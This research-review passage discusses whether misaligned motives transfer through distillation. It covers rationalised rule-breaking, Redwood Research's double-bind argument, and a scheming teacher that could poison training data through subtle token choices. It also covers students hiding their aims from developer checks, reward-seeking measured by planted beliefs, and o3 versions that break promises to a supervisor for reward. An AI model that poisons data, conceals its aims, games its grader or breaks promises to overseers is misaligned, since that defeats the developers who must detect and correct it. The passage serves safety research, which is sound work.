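Anyone who read the reasoning in this experiment could see the intention. Filtering by final answer evidently doesn't remove it, but we can't tell whether a student trained on the programs alone would inherit it. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers that training on answers without reasoning would be a valuable test.

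Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, studied a motive and a forbidden behaviour it can lead to. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes, and it sometimes made up justifications for its choices. The original Qwen3.5-9B was the control teacher. Each teacher wrote three data sets, and a separate student trained on each set. The first set had dilemmas where either option was allowed, the second had dilemmas where a rule required the guaranteed option, and the third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the rule.

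Students of the gambling teacher learned to rationalise breaking the rule, and this could happen even when they had trained on dilemmas without a rule to break. The effect also appeared in a Gemma student and a Llama student. A filter for rule-breaking would have removed nothing from the dilemmas without a rule. But the teacher's choices in those dilemmas presumably showed its taste for gambles, so the students inherited a visible motive and applied it where it was forbidden.

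### The distillation double bind

Suppose a developer has a capable model that may be hiding bad aims, and distils it into a model that is probably benign. Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026) argues that the developer may get either a misaligned student that is "easier to incriminate" than its teacher, if the misalignment transfers, or a capable and benign replacement, if it doesn't.

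The first outcome is useful only if the student inherits the teacher's aims but not its skill at hiding them. *Researchers Discuss the Dilemma of Distilling Misaligned AI Models*, an AI-written news summary of the post, describes this strategy as making the student a "snitch". The misaligned students in earlier experiments were easy to detect, but so were their teachers. A teacher that hides its aims fills the transfer set with good behaviour, which trains the student to behave well in the situations that developers check.

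There is still some reason to expect the student to reveal its motive by mistake. Hiding it requires good judgement about when a test is real, and a weaker student may judge badly. Redwood Research also speculates that the student might imitate a range of possible schemers rather than become one coherent schemer, and that some of these would follow poor strategies that developers could detect.

A misaligned student is strong evidence that its teacher is misaligned only if aligned teachers rarely produce misaligned students. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the teacher is misaligned, and that half of misaligned teachers produce a visibly misaligned student. If 5% of aligned teachers also do so, finding such a student raises the probability that the teacher is misaligned to 71%. If 20% of aligned teachers do, it rises only to 38%. One commenter on the post calls it "pretty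 unlikely" that an aligned teacher would produce a misaligned student. That seems reasonable for serious misalignment, but harmless distillation data can weaken a student's refusals even when the teacher's are intact. The developer should therefore distil a trusted teacher on the same queries and compare the students.

Some evidence supports the hope for a benign replacement. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, into American models to improve their financial reasoning. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher for topics sensitive in China than for matched controls. The students got better at finance, but their censorship stayed at the level of the original American models.

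But a student that learned from its own answers reached the same score in finance as one taught by the more advanced Chinese model. The improvement may therefore not have depended on anything only the teacher knew, whereas a developer replacing a dangerous model needs the student to learn abilities it can't get elsewhere. The result also contrasts with the censorship that Conmy's Llama student picked up from a Qwen teacher's answers to general questions. The teachers, students and queries all differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Perhaps answers about finance carry less information about a model's general outlook.

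The double bind also leaves out partial transfer. A student could inherit enough of a motive to be dangerous but too little for tests to detect. According to the news summary, the post argues that abilities and misalignment may transfer at different speeds, so stopping distillation at the right time could give a student most of the ability and little of the misalignment. That isn't guaranteed, since a few thousand correct answers were enough to pass on much of the disposition of Tang and Yen's Qwen teachers.

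### A teacher that shapes its own answers

The teachers in these experiments had no plan to influence their students. A scheming teacher might, and Redwood Research warns that it could poison the distillation data in ways much less obvious than bad actions. If it can choose freely between two equally good words at one token in fifty, a thousand-token answer gives it 20 chances to subtly influence the data, and 10,000 such answers give it 200,000.

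That room would be hard for the teacher to use, because it would have to predict which choices move this particular student towards the teacher's aims, and the effect of a word or digit depends on the student's weights. A student built on the same model would be the easiest target, because the teacher could study its own reactions. To counter this, developers could have a trusted model rewrite the answers, although light paraphrasing didn't stop dispositions from passing to the student in Tang and Yen's work.

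A scheming teacher would also have to decide whether to pass on its aims. Passing them on might create a student that exposes the teacher, while keeping them out of the training data would help developers replace the teacher with a safer model. This dilemma is the most convincing part of the double-bind argument. It would be weaker if the teacher could pass on its caution along with its aims, because the student would then be less likely to expose it.

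Redwood Research suggests a way to catch poisoned or sabotaged data during distillation. The student starts out benign but too weak to understand the sabotage, and by the end it may understand it but lie about it. In between, it may go through a period when it understands the sabotage and is still honest. Developers could leave the most suspicious examples until late in training and, as the student learns, question it about them in a format very different from the training data.

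### How could an inherited motive be measured?

To tell apart two motives that produce the same answers, researchers have to create a situation in which the answers would differ. Højmark and colleagues do this for reward-seeking, which they define as a model's tendency to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' wishes act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

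The researchers change what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

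where R is how often a copy uses the style f, and logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences. A preliminary version described only one party's preference, and the test failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified which party each of three test models had been trained to please.

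Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest but can finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ (approximate) |
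|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A test of inheritance could use teachers from the same study. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points towards what it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model. Researchers could have both models write correct answers to the same questions, remove any sign of cheating or of reasoning about graders, and train a student on each set. They would then change what the students believe the grader prefers and measure how far their behaviour shifts. If the cheating model's student shifted by, say, 60 points and the other student by 35, the difference between the students would be 25 points, compared with 53 between their teachers, and about 47% of the motive would have transferred.

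Researchers would also need to check that the students had absorbed the documents equally well. A student that forgets what the grader rewards will look less reward-seeking than it is, and even in the original experiments models often failed to recall the planted beliefs on some tasks. Researchers should also test several kinds of query. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular type of input. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) that how far misalignment spreads from harmful training examples depends on the structure of the data.

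Planting beliefs through training is better than stating them in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise a stated conflict as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want. The method still can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. It also requires researchers to guess the motive. They can swap a model's beliefs about graders because they suspect it cares about graders, but they wouldn't know which beliefs to swap for an aim nobody has thought of.
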